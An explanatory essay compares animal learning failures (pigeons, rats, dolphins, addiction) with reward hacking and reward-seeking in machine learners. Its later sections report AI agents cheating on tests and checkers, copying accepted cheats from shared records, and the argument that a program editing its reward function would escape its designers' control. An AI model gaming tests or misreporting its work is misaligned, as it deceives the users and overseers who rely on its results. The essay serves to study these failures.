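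Suppose that food gives a pigeon a reward of 1, and that the pigeon has correctly learned that waiting is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. Let v be its average reward per trial. The model gives the two actions these scores:

waiting: (1 − ω)(1 − v)

pecking: (1 − ω)(0 − v) + ωv

Here ω (omega) is the weight of the innate response, between 0 and 1. The first part of each score compares the action's learned value with the average. The extra term, ωv, is the pull of the light, which grows with the reward the pigeon expects.

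Suppose ω is 0.8. A pigeon that has always waited gets all the food, so v is 1. Waiting then scores 0.2 × 0 = 0, while pecking scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. The pigeon therefore tends to peck, although it knows that pecking earns nothing. As the pigeon loses food, v falls and the light attracts it less. When v reaches 0.25, both actions score 0.15, and below that waiting scores higher. Waiting then brings back the food, which raises v and makes the light attractive again.

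The model pigeon usually takes the action with the higher score, but not always. It waits with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−5d))

where d is the score for waiting minus the score for pecking, and 5 is the value that Dayan and colleagues chose for how consistently the pigeon follows the scores. With ω at 0.8, the pigeon settles at waiting on about 38% of trials and so gets 38% of the food. With ω at 0.2 it waits on 95% of trials, and with no innate pull it waits on 99%.

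In this model, the pigeon's learned choices and its innate approach response both serve to get food, but the innate response has only a few fixed ways of doing so. Dayan and colleagues cite Wolfgang Köhler's observation that dogs released far from food behind a fence ran around the fence to get it, while dogs released close to the food ran straight at it and got stuck. The close dogs' behaviour looks like impatience. Dayan and colleagues suspect that innate approach explains some short-sighted choices, such as a dieter's failure to walk past a cream bun. They don't think it explains all of them, because people also discount the future heavily in abstract tasks with nothing to approach.

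The model does not by itself explain why the pigs' behaviour took weeks to deteriorate. Dayan and colleagues suggest that an animal still planning its actions can foresee that rooting will delay its food. Once carrying coins becomes a habit, the animal no longer considers the consequences, and the innate response meets less resistance. They propose testing this by damaging brain areas that support planning or habit. A weakness of the whole account is that ω must be estimated from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

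Negative automaintenance is evidence against both the optimality claim and a simple form of the mechanism claim. The pigeons earn less food than they could, and they keep pecking at the light even though each peck cancels the food and is never rewarded. They learn from reward that the light predicts food, but not how to respond to it.

### Rats that go to the sign

How strongly a cue attracts an animal also varies within a species. In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues reported an experiment in which a lever appeared shortly before rats received food. Some rats, called sign-trackers, went to the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, went to the place where the food would arrive. The food came whatever the rats did, so neither habit reduced how much they got. Both groups had evidently learned that the lever meant food.

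Their dopamine signals differed, however. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* summarises recordings from the nucleus accumbens over six training sessions. The sign-trackers' dopamine response to the lever grew while their response to the food shrank, as expected of a reward prediction error. In the goal-trackers, both responses stayed fairly stable.

*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* argues that if dopamine signalled only prediction errors, two groups that had learned the same prediction should have shown the same change. It favours the theory of incentive salience, in which dopamine makes a cue attractive in itself. In support, it cites experiments in which blocking dopamine receptors, or suppressing dopamine neurons while the cue was present, disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. There is also evidence that goal-tracking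 depends on one type of dopamine receptor, so the difference may be less sharp than these experiments suggest.

Lesaint and colleagues' model keeps the prediction error but attaches values to objects, such as the lever and the food tray, instead of to whole situations. The tray is always present and usually empty, so in the model it loses value between trials. Food would then continue to surprise a rat that attends to the tray, which could explain why the goal-trackers' response to food didn't fade. If this is right, both groups use prediction errors but differ in what they learn about and in how much that learning influences their actions.

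### Superstitious pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner argued that an animal can come to act as if it were causing rewards that would have come anyway. He put eight hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six developed movements so distinct that two observers could count them and agree exactly. One bird turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

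Skinner thought that each bird happened to be doing something when the food came and then did it more often, which made it likely to be doing the same thing the next time food came. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. One pigeon learned to hop from side to side, and after Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost ended. He compared such behaviour to a gambler's rituals for changing his luck.

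Greedy exploitation, which means always choosing the action with the highest estimated value, would produce the same result. Suppose a bird gives every movement a value of 0 until food follows it. If the bird happens to turn just before the first delivery, turning gains value and the bird turns again. Food keeps coming, so the value never falls, and the bird never discovers that standing still would work equally well and save it the effort of turning.

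Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds, and recorded what each bird did in every second between deliveries. After long training, different birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or pecked the floor soon after eating. Food rarely came straight after these movements, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. Later in the interval, the birds pecked at the wall around the food opening and usually kept going until the food arrived.

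Food did regularly follow this pecking, but that doesn't explain how it began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were most often doing that when food came. In Skinner's account, they should have done it more and more. Instead they abruptly stopped and began to peck the wall. One bird changed between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked the wall before. Once a bird started pecking, it continued for the rest of the experiment, between 45 and 140 sessions.

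Staddon and Simmelhag thought this was closer to Pavlov's conditioning. Food makes pigeons peck, and after training they also peck when food is due. Other experiments count against accidental reward as the explanation. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes several in which pigeons first had to peck a key for food and then got food at similar intervals without having to peck. Food would still have followed many of their pecks by chance, but pecking often fell nearly to zero.

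Accidental reward may still explain some of what Skinner saw. Staddon and Simmelhag acknowledged that the Pavlovian explanation did not cover everything. One of their birds kept its head in the food opening until they changed its schedule, and other laboratories had seen movements other than pecking persist for a long time. Skinner's hopping pigeon is also hard to explain as a feeding response. But his experiment is much weaker evidence of false credit than its fame suggests, because he did not record what each bird was doing throughout the interval.

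### What innate responses save an animal from learning

Evolution is unlikely to have produced responses that usually lose animals food. In the wild, a sight that predicts food is usually the food itself or something close to it, and food rarely retreats twice as fast as an animal approaches it. Autoshaping also produces reliable pecking sooner than rewarding only the pecks does. Dayan and colleagues argue that evolution has tested these responses so thoroughly that animals should normally give them a lot of weight, but might reduce that weight where the responses keep failing.

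Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested how much of the response is inborn. They force-fed chicks food and water from hatching, so that the birds could not approach or peck at either. They lit a key before each forced delivery of food or water, and withheld the food or water if the chick responded to the key. The chicks still approached the key and made feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do this when the lit key was followed by sand.

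Those chicks had to learn that the light meant food, but they did not have to learn to eat by pecking. A learner without the inborn response would have to find the right movement by trial and error among all those its body can make, and might starve first. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the agents' inborn dislike of thirst similarly reduced how much they had to learn. But an inborn response is hard to suppress when it does harm.

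### Habits and false credit in machines

Language models also bring habits to a task from pretraining, when they learn to predict text. In Austin and colleagues' bandit task, for example, Qwen3-32B favoured the option named "Highest". This habit usually works, because things called "highest" in ordinary text generally are the highest, but here, as with the pigeons, it overrode the evidence from the task.

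The resemblance may not go much further. A pigeon's urge to peck depends on expecting food, and Williams and Williams found that the birds kept pecking at a light only if it was paired with food. A name's influence on choice comes from the way people use words, and an experimenter can avoid it much more easily by renaming the options.

Machines can also credit reward to something that merely accompanied it. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained programs on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the programs ran past it. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Nothing in the programs' training had distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end, whereas Skinner's pigeons could have tested their rituals by standing still.

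Rulin Shao and colleagues reported a closer parallel to free food in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model for mathematics, with several kinds of misleading reward, including rewards given at random. The model already worked through 65% of problems by writing computer code, and training raised this to over 90%. As with Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons, rewards that did not depend on behaviour brought out a tendency the learner already had. But pigeons peck because that is how they eat, whereas Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to a step in the training algorithm, which engineers can change. That step limits the size of each update and happens to favour answers the model already tends to give.

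## Getting the reward without doing the task

The pigeons that kept pecking earned less grain than they could have. A learner can also earn plenty of reward without doing the task the reward was for, which researchers call reward hacking. In the 1970s, for example, a trainer gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought him, and one dolphin reportedly began tearing up paper to have more pieces to trade.

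### When a stand-in can fail

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that the learner actually gets. The two are hackable if there is some pair of policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

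Here J is the expected total reward from following a policy. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone (reward 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (reward 0), while the owner prefers the opposite. If the robot gets 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, the problem disappears. The robot still has no reason to clean the kitchen, but no change that earns it more reward leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms.

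That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean the attic half the time and otherwise do nothing. This earns an average of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing, yet the owner would rather have the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a learner can adjust its probabilities freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. If the learner has only a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding a technical condition on the list.

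The definition is strict, because one pair of wrongly ranked policies is enough to rule out a proxy, even if no learner would ever move from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts instead from some ordinary way of behaving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. It defines reward hacking as the case where the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the ordinary behaviour did. Rewarding dolphins with fish for litter could meet the correlation condition, because more fish meant a cleaner pool as long as the dolphins just collected what they came across.

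Wireheading means acting directly on the reward signal instead of on the world it is meant to measure. A robot that overwrites the memory holding its reward is wireheading, unlike one that hacks its reward by pushing dirt under a rug. Skalse and colleagues treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, because a designer could in principle write a reward function that penalises tampering. The boundary is clearer in animals, where reward is a brain signal. A dolphin that cheats its trainer still has to eat the fish to get the signal, whereas an electrode can produce the signal directly in the brain.

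### Dolphins and rats that beat the rules

One day in the summer of 1978, a dolphin called Spock kept bringing pieces of brown paper to the trainer Jim Mullen at Marine World in Redwood City, California. An assistant looked through the pool windows and saw that Spock was tearing off one piece per trip from a paper bag lodged behind an inlet pipe. At one point the whole bag came out, and Spock pushed it back before tearing off a small piece. Futility Closet's *Tursiops Economicus* reproduces the story from a 2011 book by the psychologist Diana Reiss, who heard it from Mullen.

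Kelly, a dolphin at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies in Mississippi, is more famous than Spock, but the evidence for the story is weaker. In the version on the blog *there is someone in there* (2017), Kelly realised that a small piece of paper earned as much fish as a large sheet, and kept a supply of paper under a weight in the pool. The story has circulated in newspapers and popular books since at least 2003, but apparently no published study supports it. Spock's story comes from the man who handed over the fish, though it is one person's recollection, published 33 years after the event.

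Neither story includes a record of how the behaviour began. This matters because, as Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory (2010) explain in *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?*, planning, trial and error, and lucky discovery can all lead to the same behaviour. A dolphin might tear a sheet of paper by accident, earn a whole fish for the scrap and, by the law of effect, become more likely to tear paper again.

Kuczaj and colleagues therefore tested two dolphins whose experience they knew. The dolphins had watched divers drop four weights, one at a time, into a device that then released a fish. When the weights were far from the device, both dolphins soon began to carry several at once, which they had never seen anyone do. This suggests that dolphins can plan, although *Common bottlenose dolphin (Tursiops truncatus) problem solving strategies* reports another test in which they failed to. The result doesn't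 establish that Spock or Kelly planned anything, and reward hacking doesn't require planning.

The online post *Has anyone researched specification gaming with biological animals?* quotes a published study in which rats received shocks through a floor of metal bars. Current flowed through a rat only if it touched two bars. Some rats broke the circuit by balancing their hind paws on one bar and propping their front paws against the wall. The researchers saw this themselves, but say only that it happened occasionally.

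In all these cases the animal's own reward worked normally. Spock got real fish, and the rats avoided pain. The fault was in the trainer's or experimenter's rule. Mullen wanted a clean pool but rewarded Spock for each piece of paper. Rewarding him by weight would have removed the reason to tear the paper.

### Electrodes in place of food

James Olds and Peter Milner came much closer to wireheading. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was sending brief currents through an electrode in a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last one. He and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves, and published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

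Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. A rat pressed a pedal about 25 times in the first hour even when pressing it did nothing, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered current to the most effective part of the brain, the rat pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again.

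Olds considered whether this was just a compulsion that developed in a small box, so he had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on average on day one and 12 seconds on day four, so they were learning their way to the pedal. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and endured much more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

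The effect depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were physically exhausted. But one rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, seemed to have had enough after 1,000 presses. It pressed that many times a day whether it had one hour or the whole day.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 thirsty rats half-hour sessions in which they could press one lever for brain stimulation and another for water, which they could get at no other time. The same rats later chose between stimulation and food while hungry. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept drinking and eating.

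Rossi and Stutz tested whether the stimulation had switched off hunger and thirst. They recorded when each rat had stimulated itself, then replayed the same pattern of current while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as usual, so they apparently still needed both but preferred the current when they had to choose. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, where reward is a reduction in the body's needs, the electrode supplies the reward without reducing the need.

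In all eight self-depriving rats, the electrode was either in a dense bundle of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus or in the ventral tegmental area, one of the regions where Schultz recorded dopamine neurons. These rats had also pressed faster for stimulation than the others from the start. So not every rat with an electrode will deprive itself. The experimenters also had to install both the electrode and the lever. Whether the rats wanted the signal itself or only repeated what had produced it is a separate question.

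### A drug as an error that never goes away

Addictive drugs can also act on the brain's reward system directly, without surgery. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that they work by corrupting temporal-difference learning. Normally the error shrinks to zero as the learner comes to expect the reward. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however much of it the animal expects. Redish added this surge to the error as a term D, and assumed that the error after taking the drug could never fall below D. In simplified form,

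δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

Suppose a cue leads to a drug with an ordinary reward r of 1 and a surge D of 0.025, the figures from one of Redish's simulations. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate α be 0.3, and let nothing follow the drug. The cue's value rises to about 1 over the first ten doses or so. The value of a cue for juice with the same r would level off there, but each further dose of the drug adds 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075, so the drug cue's value reaches 1.67 after 100 doses and 8.4 after 1,000. After about 280 doses, it exceeds the value of a cue for food with a reward of 3.

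The minimum matters more than the surge, because without the minimum the value would settle at 1.025, where the learner's expectation cancels out both the surge and the ordinary reward.

The model explains why drug use can begin as an ordinary pleasure and become compulsive, and why price matters less to long-term users. It also predicts that dopamine responds to both the cue and the drug, and Redish cites recordings from rats in which it did. But he thought it "highly unlikely" that value really grows without limit. In a variant in which dopamine lost 1% of its effect with each dose, the simulated addict behaved similarly, but all values stayed finite.

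Redish also predicted that cocaine would not produce blocking. Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about a new cue because the outcome no longer surprised them, but in Redish's model, cocaine always leaves an error of at least D to learn from. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found blocking. Rats that already associated one stimulus with cocaine learned less about a second one than rats without that experience.

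This is strong evidence against the model in its original form. It is also puzzling, because Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking by stimulating dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived. Timing may explain the difference, since their laser produced a burst at an exact moment, whereas cocaine raises dopamine over minutes.

Studies of long-term use suggest that the error signal doesn't stay large. NIDA's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes recordings of dopamine neurons in rats that had previously given themselves cocaine. The neurons responded more weakly and less precisely to unexpected rewards, and failed to pause when an expected reward didn't come. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* reports brain imaging in which people with cocaine addiction also had a weakened error signal. These findings show lasting effects of the drug and don't measure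 the dopamine surge it causes, but a missing pause could make a drug habit hard to unlearn even if the drug's learned value didn't grow. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, argue more broadly that addiction can result from several different faults in decision-making.

### Rats that choose company

In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug, such as methamphetamine, and a short time with another rat. Even rats that met the criteria for addiction overwhelmingly chose company. This counts against the idea that a drug's value only ever rises, since experienced rats would then eventually choose the drug over almost anything. The preference for company weakened when the experimenters delayed it or combined it with shocks.

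In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, mice learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. Four 15-minute sessions with a companion in a different place reversed the preference, as in earlier work with rats, but four more sessions with cocaine were enough to overcome this effect.

Rats can seem to want cocaine more than they do. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* measured how hard rats would work for cocaine and for water sweetened with saccharin. When a ten-minute wait was added after every reward, the rats worked far less for cocaine but just as hard for sweet water. This is probably because cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat with some still in its body presses the lever more, regardless of how much it values the next dose.

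These results suggest that a drug's appeal depends heavily on what else is available, though they don't mean that drugs are harmless. A rat alone in a cage with a drug lever has few other rewards to choose from.

### Cues that no longer track fitness

Animals also make mistakes when they rely on cues that nobody designed. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. He also described oystercatchers that tried to incubate a giant artificial egg rather than their own. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus.

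An evolutionary trap is a similar mistake that occurs when a change in the environment makes a once-reliable cue misleading. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like the females but much larger. Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt also polarises light, so some mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die.

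Skalse and colleagues' distinction between a limited and an unlimited set of policies helps to explain these traps. An oystercatcher's ancestors chose only among real eggs of slightly different sizes, and a preference for larger ones may have ranked those well enough. The same preference ranks a giant artificial egg first, even though it will never hatch, because the preference evolved without such eggs among the options.

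Traps differ from Spock's trick in that the animal doesn't have to learn the behaviour from reward. The mayfly's response is innate, so it lays its eggs on a road without any training, and it learns nothing from losing them. Only natural selection can correct the mistake, over generations, if the population survives long enough.

### Agents that pass the test

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at OpenAI described an early example in machines, a program that played a boat-racing game. Its reward came from the game's score, which increased when the boat hit targets along the course, and nothing in its training indicated that the aim was to finish the race. The program learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

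That excuse does not apply to language-model agents, which write and run code and can read what the user wants. Tests are often used to judge whether software works. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, where it could usually see how its work would be scored. On a broader set of software tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and its answer was no every time. Later in 2025, the *ImpossibleBench* benchmark gave models tests that contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems in one version.

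Newer agents still cheat, though how often depends strongly on the situation. In September 2026, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* described a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the automatic checker and saved it in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

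*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

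Seeing another agent's success had a larger effect. In the teams, 94% of agents cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
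| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because it looks permitted, or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so apparent permission matters, but most agents still copied. Cheating also spread when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

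Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents kept the share down to 12%.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% for fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes. But in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second problem.

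These figures are better evidence of how easily a model that seldom cheats on its own can be led to cheat by what it reads. They don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because it was impossible to pass every test without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents' weights were fixed, so the agents weren't learning from reward during the experiments either.

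### The same gap, different learners

In all these failures, a measurable proxy stands in for something harder to measure: pieces of litter for a clean pool, polarised light for water, passed tests for working code. The proxy may work well until the learner gets better at pursuing it or meets new options. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A designer who checked only the early part of such a run would think the proxy was good.

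The cases differ in who set the reward, and so in whether anyone can correct it. Mullen could look through the pool windows and change his rule the next day, and an engineer can correct a faulty test, but nobody can change a mayfly's response to polarised light. A trainer's rule also only adds to the rewards an animal already has, so a dolphin that cheats its trainer may still be meeting its own needs well, whereas the program in the boat race had no other reward.

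These cases also differ in whether the learner understands the purpose of the task. The mayfly and the boat-racing program could not have known it. Spock may have known that Mullen wanted a clean pool, but nothing in the story shows this. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions, so ignorance can't explain why they broke it. Being able to instruct agents also makes new remedies possible, such as warnings. In one of Vaid's team experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

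Understanding can also widen the consequences of cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect in other training set-ups. In Anthropic's experiments, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the later misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time. What the model learned from cheating evidently depended on what it had been told about cheating, which an experimenter could not explain to a rat.

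## Whether a learner trained by reward comes to seek reward

A rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour for brain stimulation may not want reward as such. By the law of effect, it would press again simply because a strong signal followed its earlier presses. A clearer test would be to tell the rat what the lever does before it has felt the current, and see whether it goes to the lever. Nobody can tell a rat this, but people hear about drugs before they try them, and researchers can tell a language model how its work will be scored.

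In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) states the motive claim in terms of a choice. A learner seeks reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

### Why a capable learner might aim at reward

The argument that a capable learner will come to seek reward has four premises:

1. Training strengthens whatever thoughts and habits lead to high reward.
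2. A capable learner can work out that something is scoring it, and roughly what the score depends on.
3. Aiming at the score earns at least as much reward as aiming at the task, and earns more whenever the scoring is faulty.
4. Aiming at the score helps in every task, while an aim such as collecting coins helps only in some, so varied training strengthens it most often.

If all four are true, long training on many tasks should produce a learner that aims for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, apply much of this reasoning to language models, whose answers an automated grader scores during training. They add that this aim would be hard to detect or remove. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what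 the developers intended, so training does not penalise it.

### Turner's objection

Turner replies that reward changes a learner but need not become its goal. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends and the taste produces reward. Their brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "seeing friends will be fun". This makes them keener on pizza and friends, but it would make them keener on reward itself mainly if they had been thinking about reward when they decided to go.

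In another of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later discovers that the button produces its reward. If training has given it the aim of putting rubbish away, it has no reason to press the button, and it has a reason not to, because pressing would reinforce button-pressing and turn it into a robot that leaves rubbish lying around.

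Turner also denies that selecting learners for high reward must produce learners that want reward. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but the animals mostly want food, safety and mates. If a learner gets reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects as strongly for wanting red objects as for wanting reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume it tries every action often enough, which for a person would include taking cocaine.

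Turner limits the argument to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE. At the time of the essay, Turner had not yet analysed language models that undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining. Turner also expects capable learners to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their other aims.

### Avoiding a drug that would be rewarding

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains how a learner can act against its own reward function. The reward function responds to what actually happens, so the learner needs a value function, learned from past rewards, to compare plans it has not yet carried out. Training brings the two functions closer together, but they can differ on anything new.

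Byrnes's example is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted. Suppose the drug would produce a reward of 10, but the person has seen what addiction does and values taking it at −5. They choose by value, so they stay away and never get the reward that would change their estimate. If they did take the drug, the prediction error would be 10 − (−5) = 15, ignoring later effects. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value would rise to −0.5. A second dose would raise it to 2.65, and they would start choosing the drug. Someone who foresees this has a good reason to refuse the first dose.

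Some people also take medicine to stop themselves from giving in. Naltrexone blocks the receptors that opioids act on, so a person who takes it gets little pleasure from heroin. Disulfiram makes people ill if they drink alcohol. Byrnes describes taking either drug as editing one's own reward function to agree with one's value function. That description fits naltrexone better, since disulfiram changes what alcohol does to the body without changing how much the person dislikes feeling ill.

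However, avoiding a drug doesn't refute the motive claim, because addiction also reduces later reward. If the drug gives a reward of 10 now and −1 at every later step, and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the discounted later losses add up to 0.95/0.05 = 19, more than the 10 gained. A person who cared only about total discounted reward would refuse it too.

A better test would remove the harm. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would not plug in, though answers about imaginary machines are weak evidence of what people want. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

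A gap between reward and value can be a problem for someone designing a machine. People who avoid heroin are acting sensibly by their own standards, but a program that blocked or edited its reward function would be escaping its designers' control. Byrnes points out that correcting the program afterwards could be too late, because it would already have carried out its plan.

### Wanting and liking

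The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that animals can want something without enjoying it, and vice versa. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, which researchers take as signs of enjoyment and dislike. Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine fibres reaching the striatum in a group of rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube-feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar as much as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet food but did not seem to enjoy it more.

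Rats can even want something that hurts. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague gave rats a metal rod that delivered a shock when touched. In some rats, they used a laser to activate neurons in the amygdala during encounters with the rod. These rats kept returning to touch the rod, although it shocked them each time.

In an earlier experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The experimenters then gave them drugs that produced a strong need for salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it. Rats guided by a stored average of past reward would have kept away, because the salt had only ever tasted unpleasant to them.

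These results make the motive claim harder to state. If reward means pleasure, the claim is false of the rats that returned to the shock rod, because the rod gave them no pleasure. If it means the dopamine signal, the rats without dopamine show that an animal needs dopamine to pursue food, but not that it is pursuing dopamine. The salt-hungry rats seem to have wanted salt. A weakness in all this work is that lip-licking may not measure pleasure, since rats with only a working brainstem also lick their lips at sugar.

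### Replies to Turner

One reply is that language models can already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because they read about reward, graders and AI training during pretraining, whereas people learn to care about friends long before they hear of dopamine. If a model thinks about the grader while solving a problem and gets a high score, training can strengthen that thought like any other. Turner accepted this point in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

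Another reply is that selection stops being even-handed when the grader makes mistakes. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, summarises a simple model in which a highly rewarded action strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of other motives. Suppose a learner acts on one of two motives, doing the task or pleasing the grader, and each update multiplies the odds of the grader motive by

e^(αΔ)

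Here α is the learning rate and Δ is the average extra reward earned by acting on the grader motive. If the grader is always right, Δ is 0 and the odds never change, as Turner's argument about red objects implies. If 5% of tasks have faulty tests that only a learner aiming at the grader will pass, Δ is 0.05. With α at 0.1, a grader motive that starts out producing 1% of actions would produce half of them after about 920 updates.

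The same model shows how the argument could fail. If thinking about the grader wastes effort and lowers the average reward by 0.05, the advantage disappears. Training also cannot strengthen a motive that never occurs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers may eventually replace these invented numbers with measured ones.

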